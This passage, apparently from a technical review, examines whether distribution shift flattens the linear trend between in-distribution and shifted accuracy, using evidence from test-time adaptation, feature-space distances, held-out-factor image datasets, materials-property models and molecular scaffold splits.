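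Kim and colleagues tested seven such methods on nine shifts, using only severity level 5 for corruptions. Without adaptation, CIFAR-10 models with 92% to 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from 10% to 50% on the worst shifts, which include Gaussian noise, so the points scattered widely and did not form a flat line. After adaptation with TENT, R² on Gaussian noise rose from below 0.4 to about 1. On Camelyon17, which tests models on tissue slides from a new hospital, it rose from 0.33 to 0.97.

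Their explanation uses the Gaussian model of the previous section, in which the probit slope is exactly α/γ if a shift only rescales the class means by α and the noise by γ. Isotropic noise breaks this condition in pixels, so Kim and colleagues checked it in feature space instead, on the vectors that each network computes just before its final classification step. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two means point in the same direction, or when two covariances have the same shape. Here are their results for Gaussian noise:

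| Networks | Similarity of class means | Similarity of covariances | R² of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation, not adapted | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| No normalisation | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Layer normalisation | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Batch normalisation, adapted with BN_Adapt | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The trend is straighter when the features are more similar. The text of the paper gives 0.39 rather than 0.18 for the unadapted networks, which is still a weak fit. After adaptation, the shift that remains in feature space is close to a pure change of scale. Kim and colleagues estimated α and γ from the features and predicted a slope of 0.751 for BN_Adapt, compared with a fitted slope of 0.758. The match was looser when they varied the length of training, where they predicted 0.782 and the fitted slope was 0.838.

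This is good evidence, but it doesn't settle the mechanism. The theory also requires an intercept of zero, and the comparison covers only the slopes. T3A, which adjusts only the final layer and leaves the features unchanged, also produced an R² of 0.80 for accuracy. Kim and colleagues note that this is lower than with BN_Adapt, but it is well above that of any unadapted network, so aligned features can't be the whole explanation.

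Even when adapted models fall close to a line, their accuracy under shift can remain low. On ImageNet-C shot noise, where this happened, shifted accuracy was still about 40 points below ID accuracy. Adaptation also changes both axes, because Kim and colleagues measure ID accuracy on the adapted network as well.

Adaptation changes neither the corrupted images nor their pixel-space distance from the training images, so a rule based on the images alone cannot explain why the linear trend returns after adaptation. A feature-space version of the hypothesis fits better, since adaptation moves the shifted features closer to the training features. However, these experiments change the models while holding severity at its maximum, so they do not show what happens to the slope as severity rises.

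### Lost signal and missing coverage

Higher severity can lower accuracy by destroying information that no classifier could recover, or by producing images that are still readable but unlike anything in the training data. Information can also be lost in images within the support of the training distribution, such as a photograph taken in thick fog when the training data include thick-fog pictures from the same camera.

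The previous section's example with one strong and one faint feature shows how to separate the two causes. The best linear classifier for the clean data uses both features and scores 96.5%. We add noise of equal strength to both features and compare that classifier with the best one for the noisy data. The gap between clean accuracy and the best possible noisy accuracy comes from lost signal. The rest of the first classifier's drop in accuracy comes from fitting it to data without the noise.

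| Standard deviation of added noise | Fitted to clean data | Fitted to noisy data | Loss from lost signal | Loss from missing coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93.0% | 94.1% | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 90.8% | 5.7 points | 9.5 points |
| 0.5 | 68.8% | 87.9% | 8.6 points | 19.1 points |
| 1 | 60.0% | 82.0% | 14.5 points | 22.0 points |
| 3 | 53.4% | 65.8% | 30.7 points | 12.4 points |

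At moderate severity, missing coverage causes most of the loss, because the clean-data classifier relies heavily on the faint feature, which the noise swamps. At the highest severity, lost signal causes most of the loss, because there is little left to learn. The severity at which one overtakes the other depends on the invented numbers, but the general shape should be common, since accuracy cannot fall much below chance.

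Real networks at level 5 seem to suffer a good deal from missing coverage. In tests by Kim and colleagues, the best adaptation method cut the average error rate from 31.4% to 15.1% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.0% to 40.8% on CIFAR-100-C. Adaptation cannot restore information that the pictures no longer contain, so lost information did not cause the errors it removed. If the CIFAR-10 models had a clean error rate of 5% to 8%, adaptation recovered roughly two-thirds of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10-C. The remaining third could come from missing coverage or lost information.

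Human vision also suggests that much of the signal survives corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study by Dodge and Karam in which people handled Gaussian noise and blur better than networks did, even after the networks had trained on those corruptions. Other studies they cite found that training on one kind of blur is not enough for networks to handle other kinds. Coverage by the training data therefore seems to be specific to each corruption. Web-scale collections may already contain many damaged pictures, which could make some severity levels more familiar than others.

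So rising severity probably both moves images away from the training data and removes signal, in proportions that vary with the severity level and the corruption type. This makes the five levels a weaker test of the hypothesis. By the mixture formula in the previous section, unreadable images flatten the trend even for models trained on the same corruption.

To isolate the effect of coverage, researchers could train one family of models on clean pictures and another on pictures with the corruption and level used in the test, then fit a line to each family at each level. Flattening in both families would point to lost signal, and flattening in only the clean-trained family would point to missing coverage. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, which is sensible for a benchmark of robustness to unfamiliar damage but means that standard ImageNet-C scores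 lack the comparison needed to test the hypothesis.

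## Distances between training and test data in feature space

Severity levels only rank versions of the same corruption. Comparing fog with pencil sketches, or with pictures from a new camera, requires a measure that works for any two sets of images. Researchers usually compute feature vectors for both sets with a trained network and measure the distance between the two sets of vectors. The slope of the accuracy trend could then be plotted against this distance for every shift. Researchers have measured these distances many times, but mostly for a different purpose.

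### How the distances work

The **Fréchet distance** treats each cloud as a normal distribution and compares their means and covariances:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and Σ₁ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training features, μ₂ and Σ₂ are those of the shifted features, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is the smallest average squared distance that points from one normal distribution must move to form the other.

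Suppose a network computes only two features, which vary independently. In the training data, both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the shifted data, the first has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The squared distance between the means is 1. For independent features, the trace term is the sum of the squared differences between standard deviations, which is (1 − 1)² + (3 − 1)² = 4. The Fréchet distance is therefore 5.

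This distance depends on the scale of the features. If we double both features and halve the weights of the final layer, the network gives the same answers, but the distance rises from 5 to 20. Fréchet distances from two different networks are therefore not directly comparable.

The **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares pairs of inputs:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(z, z′) − 2 · average k(x, z)

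Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the training data with the shifted data using a similarity measure k. MMD² is the average similarity within the training data plus the average similarity within the shifted data, minus twice the average similarity between the two. A common choice of k equals 1 for identical feature vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each dataset and 0.6 between them, MMD² is 0. If the similarity between them falls to 0.2, MMD² rises to 0.8. It reaches 1.2 when the similarity between them is 0, and stays there however much farther apart the datasets move. With this k, MMD can therefore be the same for a large shift and a much larger one.

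The **classifier-based distance** comes from domain adaptation theory, which studies how to carry a model from one data source to another. In the older error bound that Chen and Xia criticise, the distance between the input distributions concerns regions where two models of a given class disagree by more than some threshold. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any such region. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell training inputs from shifted ones and convert its error rate ε on held-out inputs into a distance:

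proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2ε)

The proxy A-distance is 0 if a classifier trained to tell training data from test data can only guess, and 2 if it never makes a mistake. If a new camera stamps a logo in the corner of each picture, the distance can reach 2 even though the logo does not stop any model from recognising a bobcat.

**Nearest-neighbour** and **Mahalanobis** distances apply to single inputs. The first is the distance from an input's feature vector to the closest training vector, or to the k-th closest. The second measures the distance to the training mean μ and takes the spread Σ of the training features into account:

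√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 in training and another has 3, an input 3 units from the mean is 3 standard deviations away along the first feature but only 1 along the second. These measures give each input its own score, so once a cutoff for "far" is chosen, they can estimate the share of a test set that lies far from the training data, even when that data is a web-scale collection. In the mixture argument for flattening, this share determines the slope.

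Chen and Xia measure covariate shift by optimal transport. They note that with finite samples, the standard estimator tends to overestimate the distance in high dimensions, and they developed a correction.

### Predicting the accuracy of one classifier

Most studies of these distances try to estimate a classifier's accuracy on an unlabelled test set. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, did this with a classifier for handwritten digits, trained on MNIST, and a classifier for photographs in 12 classes, trained on COCO. They made 3,000 test sets of digits and 1,600 of photographs from labelled images. They gave each set a new background, cut from a random photograph, and three randomly chosen changes, such as rotation or a change in brightness.

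For both classifiers, the rank correlation between Fréchet distance and accuracy was about −0.91, but all the test sets were generated the same way. Deng and Zheng therefore fitted a straight line from distance to accuracy on these synthetic sets and used it to predict accuracy on real datasets. They compared the line with a small neural network that took the distance as input, along with the mean and a compressed covariance of the features.

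| Real test set | True accuracy | Predicted from distance alone | Predicted by the neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 25.5% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (postal digits) | 64.1% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The most useful row is Caltech, whose pictures show prominent objects on simple backgrounds. They are easy to classify but very different from COCO's cluttered scenes, so the Fréchet distance is large. The straight line therefore predicts that Caltech will have the lowest accuracy of the three photograph sets, but its true accuracy is the highest.

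In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) used a range of ImageNet models to fit a linear regression from each distance to the loss of accuracy on synthetic corruptions. They then tested these regressions on natural shifts, including ImageNet-V2, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

They also tried a measure based on the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen class. The difference of confidences is the average confidence on ID images minus the average confidence on shifted images, so a fall from 85% to 70% gives a difference of 15 points. The regression converts this difference into an expected loss of accuracy. The table gives the average prediction error in percentage points when they fitted the regressions on corruptions.

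| Method | Natural shifts | Unseen corruptions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no loss of accuracy | 23 | 33 | 87 |
| Use average confidence as the prediction | 9.2 | 7.6 | 47.6 |
| Fréchet distance | Above 9.2 | 3.9 | Above 47.6 |
| MMD | 10 | Below 7.6 | Above 47.6 |
| Proxy A-distance | No clear gain on 23 | Below 7.6 | Above 47.6 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.0 | 3.9 | 38.9 |

The Fréchet distance works as well as the difference of confidences on unseen corruptions, but on natural shifts it does worse than using the model's average confidence directly, without regression. The same Fréchet distance therefore seems to correspond to different losses of accuracy for corruptions and sketches, so the common unit does not solve the problem with severity levels. Guillory and colleagues suggest that the distances may mostly capture what is peculiar to synthetic shifts, or that fitting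 the regression on synthetic data may give the wrong conversion from distance to accuracy loss.

The difference of confidences predicts better, but it is a poor substitute for shift size in the hypothesis. It measures how a model reacts to the new inputs regardless of where they lie relative to the training data, so it would show almost no shift for a model that is confidently wrong far outside the support of that data.

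Later work on label-free evaluation has mostly looked for richer descriptions of a test set. *Label-Free Model Evaluation with Semi-Structured Dataset Representations* (2021), for example, replaces the single distance with a structured summary of all the features and learns to predict accuracy from that summary, still for one given model.

### One model on many shifts, or many models on one

These studies correlate distance with accuracy for one model across many shifts, while the claim that extrapolation flattens the trend is about the slope across many models on each shift. A strong correlation therefore doesn't by itself support the claim, as the invented accuracies below illustrate.

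| | ID accuracy | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Better model, first case | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Raw slope, first case | | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Better model, second case | 90% | 78% | 66% | 54% |
| Raw slope, second case | | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

In both cases, distance predicts each model's accuracy perfectly. The slope stays at 1 in the first case and falls steadily in the second, because there the better model loses 12 points per unit of distance and the weaker one only 10. If two models have ID accuracies a₁ and a₂ and lose c₁ and c₂ points per unit of distance d, then

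raw slope = 1 − d · (c₂ − c₁) / (a₂ − a₁)

So the hypothesis requires better models to lose accuracy faster as distance grows. A study of one classifier can't test this, however strong its correlation.

Guillory and colleagues found that natural shifts lowered accuracy by an average of 25 points for AlexNet and 22 for the much more accurate ResNet-152. Corruptions lowered it by 36 and 32 points. The average raw slope between these two networks was therefore somewhat above 1 in both groups, even though the loss was about ten points larger on corruptions. This evidence against the slope flattening on larger shifts is weak because the averages combine very different shifts and shift size is measured by lost accuracy.

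The direct test would be to fit an accuracy trend for each of many shifts, then regress its slope or R² on a measured distance. Neither Deng and Zheng nor Guillory and colleagues did this, and it is not among the main results of Miller and colleagues or *Agreement-on-the-Line*. A less prominent paper may have done it. The closest work is by Kim and colleagues, who predicted the slope from the change in scale of the features. They measured the scales of the signal and the noise separately, and a single distance would have merged them.

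*Agreement-on-the-Line* estimates the slope of an accuracy trend without labels, using the agreement between models' predictions. Where the accuracy trend was strong, a 95% confidence interval for the difference between the agreement slope and the accuracy slope included zero. Where the accuracy trend had an R² of 0.75 or less, agreement was also only weakly linear. The method works for neural networks but not for the other kinds of model in the study, and it can't recover a slope where the accuracy trend has broken down.

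A harder problem is that each network has its own features. Guillory and colleagues computed distances from the features of the model whose accuracy they wanted to predict, so one shift has as many Fréchet distances as there are models. A study of slopes would have to choose one reference network to put shift size on a single axis, and the result could depend on that choice.

### Equal distances with different effects

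Even a perfect distance would not determine what happens to accuracy. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove this for any classifier while studying tabular foundation models. These are networks pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, which can classify the rows of a new table without further training. If the shifted inputs lie inside the training support, then

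loss of accuracy = average over the training distribution of (ρ − 1) · (1 if the model is wrong, 0 if it is right)

ρ is again the density ratio of shifted to training data. Examples that the model gets right add nothing to the loss, so the loss depends only on how the shift changes the probability of the region where the model makes mistakes, whereas total variation distance counts changes in probability everywhere.

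The total variation distance between training and test data does not determine whether accuracy rises or falls. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of in-distribution inputs and a shift moves 10% of the probability, so the total variation distance is 0.1. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80% if that probability moves from inputs the model gets right to inputs it gets wrong, and rises to 100% if it moves the other way. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with two shifts of equal total variation, one of which moves probability into the region where the model makes mistakes and the other out of it.

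The argument extends to slopes. Suppose a weaker model is right on 80% of inputs, and a better one is right on those and on another 10%. Each of the following shifts moves 10% of the probability:

| Probability moves | Weaker model | Better model | Raw slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| From inputs both get right to inputs both get wrong | 70% | 80% | 1 |
| From inputs both get wrong to inputs both get right | 90% | 100% | 1 |
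| From inputs both get right to inputs only the better model gets right | 70% | 90% | 2 |
| From inputs only the better model gets right to inputs both get wrong | 80% | 80% | 0 |

All four shifts have a total variation distance of 0.1 and can stay inside the training support, yet the slope ranges from 0 to 2. This is a serious problem for the premise that interpolation keeps the trend steep. Natural shifts probably rarely select such regions so precisely, but a premise about typical shifts would need evidence from many of them.

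Shifts with the same Fréchet distance can also have different slopes. An example is the Gaussian model of Miller and colleagues with two features, noise of standard deviation 1 in both, and a signal of 1.28 in the first. One covariate shift halves the noise and cuts the signal to a quarter. Another multiplies the noise by 1.35 and the signal by 1.82. Both have a Fréchet distance of about 1.3, but their probit slopes are 0.5 and 1.35.

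Real data also contain large shifts that do no harm. Nguyen and colleagues tested monitors that raise an alarm when a batch of 128 new inputs looks too different from familiar ones. They set the threshold so that a monitor would give a false alarm on about 5% of ID batches. These are the alarm rates of three distance-based monitors on some of their 14 datasets:

| Dataset | Change in accuracy | MMD | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
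|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | +9.4 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diabetes Readmission | +2.3 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Reviews | −1.5 points | 34% | 22% | 29% |
| Waterbirds | −11.6 points | 100% | 97% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | −12.4 points | 68% | 10% | 55% |
| Covertype | −83.5 points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On Adult Income, the monitors raised an alarm every time, although accuracy improved by more than nine points. On CIFAR-10.1, where accuracy fell by more than twelve points, the nearest-neighbour monitor rarely raised one. An alarm rate measures how easy a shift is to detect, which isn't quite the same as its size, but that difference is too small to explain the mismatch between alarms and accuracy changes. Nguyen and colleagues' own monitor raised fewer false alarms than these, though it still flagged some harmless shifts. They argue that no monitor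 based on features alone can perfectly separate harmful shifts from harmless ones.

### Shifts that the features barely register

Feature distances can also miss shifts that people consider obvious. Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested this on networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness, from atomic structure. They created each shift by splitting a dataset by chemistry or crystal shape, for instance into oxides and everything else, then training on the larger group and holding out the smaller one. The 5 prediction tasks, 4 types of network and 15 ways of splitting gave 264 usable combinations.

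They then tested whether 15 detectors could use the network's features to tell held-out materials from familiar ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random held-out material a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best detector averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the combinations. Among the others, a nearest-neighbour score averaged 0.512 and a Mahalanobis score 0.513.

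One reason may be that many of these materials are not unusual for the network, which fits the earlier finding that many held-out groups lie within the region that the training data cover. In 111 of the 264 combinations, the network's error was no higher on the held-out group than on familiar materials. In the other 153, distance-based detectors worked better when the error rose more. Feature distance therefore gives some information about errors, but not much. Refusing to predict for the materials with the highest anomaly scores improved on random refusal by at most 37% as much as a perfect ranking of errors would.

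Another reason is that the features may not capture the difference. Yu and colleagues trained classifiers with the correct labels to separate held-out from familiar materials. In some combinations these classifiers were almost perfect while the detectors failed, so the features contained information that the distances did not reflect. But for some tasks, even the trained classifiers did little better than chance. A small feature distance can therefore mean either that the test inputs resemble the training data or that the network has discarded whatever made them different.

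## Experiments that hold out whole regions of the data

An experimenter can decide in advance which test inputs will lie far from the training data by removing a whole region from the training set, such as every picture of a large object or every material that contains oxygen, and then testing on that region. Feature distances only estimate this afterward. Holding out a region is the most direct way to test whether extrapolation flattens the accuracy trend, but a region that people consider new may still be similar to the training data in a model's representation.

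### Pictures built from known factors

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, used four image datasets in which a few factors determine what each picture shows. dSprites has simple flat shapes, Shapes3D has coloured objects in a room, and CelebGlow has generated faces that vary in age, smile and hair colour. MPI3D, the most realistic, has photographs of objects on a robotic finger, with seven factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the height, the background colour, and the finger's position on two axes.

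Schott and colleagues trained 17 kinds of model to read the factors off a picture. They divided the data in four ways, always with about 30% of the pictures for training and 70% for testing:

- The random split draws both sets from the same distribution.
- The composition split keeps every value of every factor in training but leaves out certain combinations. In MPI3D, every training picture has a position among the lowest six of 40 steps on at least one axis, and no test picture does.
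- The interpolation split leaves out some values between others, such as the middle one of three heights.
- The extrapolation split leaves out the values at the top of each range, such as the greatest height.

They graded each model with a prediction score, which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the factor. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores about 0. Statisticians call this score R² too, but it describes one model's predictions and is not the R² of an accuracy trend. Here are the scores of an ordinary convolutional network:

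| Dataset | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 82.3 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 57.7 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 48.9 |
| CelebGlow | 95.4 | 75.9 | 86.9 | 57.9 |
| MPI3D | 99.8 | 34.7 | 26.3 | 18.3 |

On three of the datasets, performance drops a little under interpolation and a lot under extrapolation. On MPI3D, performance is nearly as bad under interpolation as under extrapolation. Composition is the hardest test on dSprites, even though each factor, taken separately, stays within its training range in all the test images.

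Schott and colleagues define the score for one factor at a time, so the figure for a whole test set presumably averages over the factors. In the MPI3D splits, on average about 1.5 of the seven factor values in a test picture were missing from training. In a separate analysis with only one unfamiliar factor per picture, the models predicted the familiar factors almost as well as on the random split. The low scores therefore come mainly from the unfamiliar values.

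The definition of the score also helps explain why the two splits look alike on MPI3D. The dataset has only three heights, and about 48% of the test pictures show the missing one. A model that recognises the two familiar heights perfectly but mistakes the missing height for a neighbouring one scores 29 for height, whether the missing height is the middle one or the greatest. Colour is another problem, because the interpolation split leaves out colour 3 of six, and it is doubtful that this colour lies between colours 2 and 4 in any way a network could use.

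In this study, "interpolation" means that a value falls between two training values, not that the training data cover it. Each combination of factors in MPI3D gives one picture, and the training and test sets share no pictures, so even the random split is extrapolation under the strict definition of support. The convolutional network scored 99.8 on the random split.

### Slopes from the published scores

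Schott and colleagues compare average scores, not slopes, but they publish the scores of all 17 kinds of model. Least-squares fits to those figures, with the random-split score on the horizontal axis, give these slopes:

| Dataset and models | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites, all 17 | 1.02 | 1.65 |
| dSprites, without the two rotation-equivariant networks | 1.22 | 1.65 |
| CelebGlow, all 17 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
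| CelebGlow, without PCL | 0.77 | 0.55 |

On dSprites the trend is steeper under extrapolation, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The two rotation-equivariant networks, whose design builds in the effect of rotating an image, have by far the lowest scores, but the trend is still steeper under extrapolation without them. Across all 17 models, both dSprites trends have an R² of roughly 0.8. On CelebGlow, which trend is steeper depends on a single model, PCL, which learns its features without labels for the factors. PCL scores 46 on the random split and −48 under extrapolation. The extrapolation trend is steeper when PCL is included and flatter when it is left out.

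These slopes are limited evidence for two reasons. First, Schott and colleagues trained a new model for each split, so the horizontal axis shows how well the same kind of model did with different training data, not the ID score of the model under test. Second, the prediction score falls in proportion to squared error, so these are error trends. An error trend can steepen while the matching accuracy trend flattens, as in the earlier example where the error trend became 300 times as steep.

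MPI3D cannot give a useful slope because too many models score near the ceiling on the random split. Ten of the 17 score between 97 and 100 there, but the same ten range from −37.5 to 54.6 on interpolation and from −37.5 to 54.1 on extrapolation. Their scores vary about as widely when middle values are left out as when extreme ones are.

### How alike the errors are

The simplest argument for flattening assumes that all models do equally badly outside the training data. Schott and colleagues tested part of this assumption by comparing the models' predictions for the extrapolated factors. On MPI3D, Shapes3D and dSprites, the predictions of any two models correlated at 0.57 or higher with each other, but at −0.48 or lower with the true values. On CelebGlow, some models' predictions had a weak positive correlation with the true values, but even the best of them looked clearly wrong.

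The models mostly erred towards the average of the training values. Suppose the training positions run from 0 to 35, with an average of 17.5, and a test picture shows position 38. If a model answers 34, its answer is 16.5 from the average, while the true position is 20.5 from it, a ratio of 0.80. Schott and colleagues computed this ratio for all the supervised and pretrained models, and few values reached 1.

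Other changes to the convolutional network and its training did not significantly improve extrapolation. These included varying the training length, depth and strength of regularisation, and adding noise, blur and other alterations to the training pictures. A small network that received the true factor values instead of learned features extrapolated almost perfectly, with scores above 99%, so the failure comes from the learned features rather than the final step that reads them.

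This is good evidence that models err in the same direction outside the training range. It is weaker evidence for a flat trend, because the models on MPI3D erred in a similar direction but by very different amounts.

### Materials with a missing element

Materials science has much larger experiments of this kind. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, published in Communications Materials in 2025, covers more than 700 tests. Each one removes a group of materials from a database, trains a model on the rest and tests it on the missing group. The materials in a group share a chemical element, a row or column of the periodic table, or a type of crystal symmetry. The models predict formation energy, which measures how stable a compound is relative to its pure elements.

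Most of these tests were easy. When the training data from the Materials Project, a database of 146,000 materials, left out one element, a graph neural network called ALIGNN had a prediction score above 0.95 for 85% of the elements. XGBoost, a much simpler method based on decision trees, scored that high for 68%. The hard cases were mainly hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To find out why, the researchers measured how well the training data cover each test set:

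1. They represented every material by the features that the trained model had learned or, for the tree-based models, by descriptors that chemists had designed.
2. They compressed these features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbours together.
3. They estimated the density of the training data at each test material by adding up small normal curves, as Ye and colleagues did.
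4. They counted a test material as covered if the density there was above 0.001.

| Missing from training | Database | Share of test materials covered | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% | Smaller errors than on ID data |
| Elements in the fifth row of the periodic table | Materials Project | 93% | Good |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% | Much worse on the uncovered 24% |
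| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% | Score above 0.9 if covered, near 0 if not |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% | Score of 0.8 if covered |

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023) presented good predictions for materials with more than four elements, the case in the first row, as an ability that emerges in large models. If the training data cover 92% of such materials, the test mostly measures interpolation. The learning curve for this test also lacked the sudden improvement that "emergent" implies.

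### What more data and training did

Of these results, the learning curves are the closest to a test of the slope. A model usually improves on ID data when it trains on more data or for longer. If the accuracy trend is steep, it should also improve on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10, where training on more data and training for longer both moved models along the same line.

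For test sets that the training data mostly cover, the materials models behaved in the same way, with ID and shifted error falling together. For the uncovered ones they did not:

- With fluorine missing, increasing ALIGNN's training set from 100 to 100,000 materials reduced its ID error but made its already poor predictions for fluorine compounds worse.
- With hydrogen missing from the Materials Project, the error on hydrogen compounds first fell and then rose as the training set grew.
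- With hydrogen missing from OQMD, a database of about a million materials, the error on hydrogen compounds rose fivefold as the training set grew from 10,000 to a million.
- With fluorine missing, the shifted error of XGBoost fell for about 20 rounds of training and then kept rising, while the ID error continued to fall.

This result supports the hypothesis more directly than any of the image results. Among models that differ only in amount of training, lower ID error comes with lower error on the shifted test set when the training data cover that set, and with little or no improvement when they don't. In the worst cases, shifted error rises as ID error falls. The compression of accuracy near chance can't explain this, because error in predicted energy has no upper limit.

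The rankings of different kinds of model are consistent with this. The models ranked in nearly the same order as they did ID when the held-out materials shared a crystal structure, but the order often changed when the materials shared an element. On the Materials Project, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the largest average ID error of the five models, 0.090 eV per atom compared with 0.033 for ALIGNN. Yet it was the best or second-best model on held-out hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen compounds. Five models are too few to fit a slope, but a steep trend would not reverse the ranking in this way.

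One weakness of this evidence is that coverage depends on the features, and the neural networks' features come from the same model whose errors coverage is meant to explain. A network that represents oxygen badly will probably both misplace oxygen compounds on the map and mispredict their energies. Reducing the features to two dimensions can also distort which points lie near one another. Yu and colleagues measured distances in the features of materials models without this reduction, and the distances did little to identify held-out groups, so the choice of method clearly matters.

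The errors on uncovered materials were also partly systematic. ALIGNN overestimated the energies of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, and for oxygen compounds the correlation was 0.9. A simple linear correction could remove much of the error. The model might therefore be useful for ranking candidate materials even where its prediction score is close to zero.

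### Coverage depends on how a model represents an element

A model can make sensible predictions for an element absent from its training data if it describes elements by properties such as their position in the periodic table or how strongly they attract electrons. These properties place chlorine, for example, among elements the model was trained on. One-hot encoding represents each element as a separate symbol, with no information about how a new element relates to the others. The materials study points out that this scheme cannot in principle generalise to a new element.

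This may explain the results of LLM-Prop, a language model that reads text descriptions of crystals. On ID data from the Materials Project, it had a smaller average error than the tree-based models, but it was the worst model in most of the tests that held out an element. *Physical Encoding Improves OOD Performance in Deep Learning Materials Property Prediction* (Fu, Omee and Hu, 2024) compared the two kinds of encoding and found that physical properties significantly improved predictions under shift, especially with small training sets.

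A good representation can make up for a small dataset. With about 1,200 materials made only from the six elements from chromium to copper, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93 on whichever element was held out, compared with 0.93 on in-distribution data. Predicting the same held-out element can therefore be interpolation for one model and extrapolation for another, which is a difficulty for a hypothesis that predicts one slope for all models from the type of shift.

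### Large errors without a clean boundary

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* reports that the average error falls as the density of training data rises, but some materials in dense regions still have large errors.

Errors can also be large when the training data partly covers a region. *Transfer Learning from Homogeneous to Heterogeneous* fine-tuned a pretrained model of atomic energies, meaning it trained the model further, on molybdenum alloys, leaving out one added element at a time. The average energy error was 77 meV per atom when fine-tuning included no examples of the element and 20 when it included some. For chromium, however, the error was 136 even with some examples.

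New versions of a database offer a less artificial test, since nobody chose the new materials by element or symmetry. Li, Persaud and colleagues (2023), in *On the redundancy in large material datasets*, trained models on older versions of three databases and tested them on materials that later versions added. The error on the added materials was often more than three times the in-distribution error, and for ALIGNN on the Materials Project it was over seven times as large. Despite this large drop in performance, the shift did not obviously flatten the learning curve. The two errors responded similarly to the amount of training data, though they fell at slightly different rates and levelled off at different points.

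Li and colleagues could also remove between 70% and 95% of the training data, mostly materials of common types, and keep the shifted error within 10% of its original level if they chose carefully what to remove. They also trained one model on a small, selected part of the 2021 Materials Project and another on ten times as much data from the 2018 version. Both did about equally well on the 2018 test set, but the first did much better on the 2021 test set. Two models with the same ID accuracy can therefore differ widely after a shift if their training data cover different regions. On a scatter plot, this would appear as a large vertical gap rather than a change in slope.

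### Molecules and proteins

Chemists who predict the properties of drug-like molecules often use a scaffold split. A scaffold is the core of a molecule, its rings and the links between them, and the split puts all molecules with the same scaffold in either the training set or the test set. Every test molecule then has a core that is absent from training, although many of its smaller fragments may still occur there. A random split of the same data provides a comparison with familiar cores.

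In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) used both splits to study how to choose a model for a shifted setting. They trained 48 small neural networks at a time, varying their width, depth and learning rate, and used rank correlation to compare the networks' order on validation data with their order on test data. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

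An ordinary scaffold split does not quite measure an accuracy trend, because the validation molecules also have unfamiliar cores. Nagarsekar and colleagues therefore built a third version for lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. The validation molecules came from the same distribution as the training data, while the test molecules still had new cores. The rank correlation was 0.72. Switching from a random to a scaffold split raised the average error of the selected model by about 15%, so the scaffold shift made the task harder without scrambling the order of the models. Other held-out regions did scramble it:

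| Task | What the training data lack | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | Cores of the test molecules | 0.72 |
| GDSC2 (drug response) | Whole drugs | 0.19 |
| Amylase (protein variants) | Changes at other positions in the protein | 0.01 |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein variants) | All variants with high fitness | −0.10 |

A rank correlation near zero can result from either a flat trend or scatter, so it does not by itself show that the ranking breaks down as the test moves farther from the training data. The two protein tasks probably fail for different reasons.

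On Amylase, the networks seem to have learned almost nothing that carries over to the test set. Many had collapsed to nearly constant predictions, and Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded those before computing the rank correlation of 0.01. In 18 of 20 repetitions, none of the remaining networks did better than always predicting the training average. Including the collapsed networks lowers the rank correlation to −0.75, because constant predictions do badly on validation data and comparatively well on the test set.

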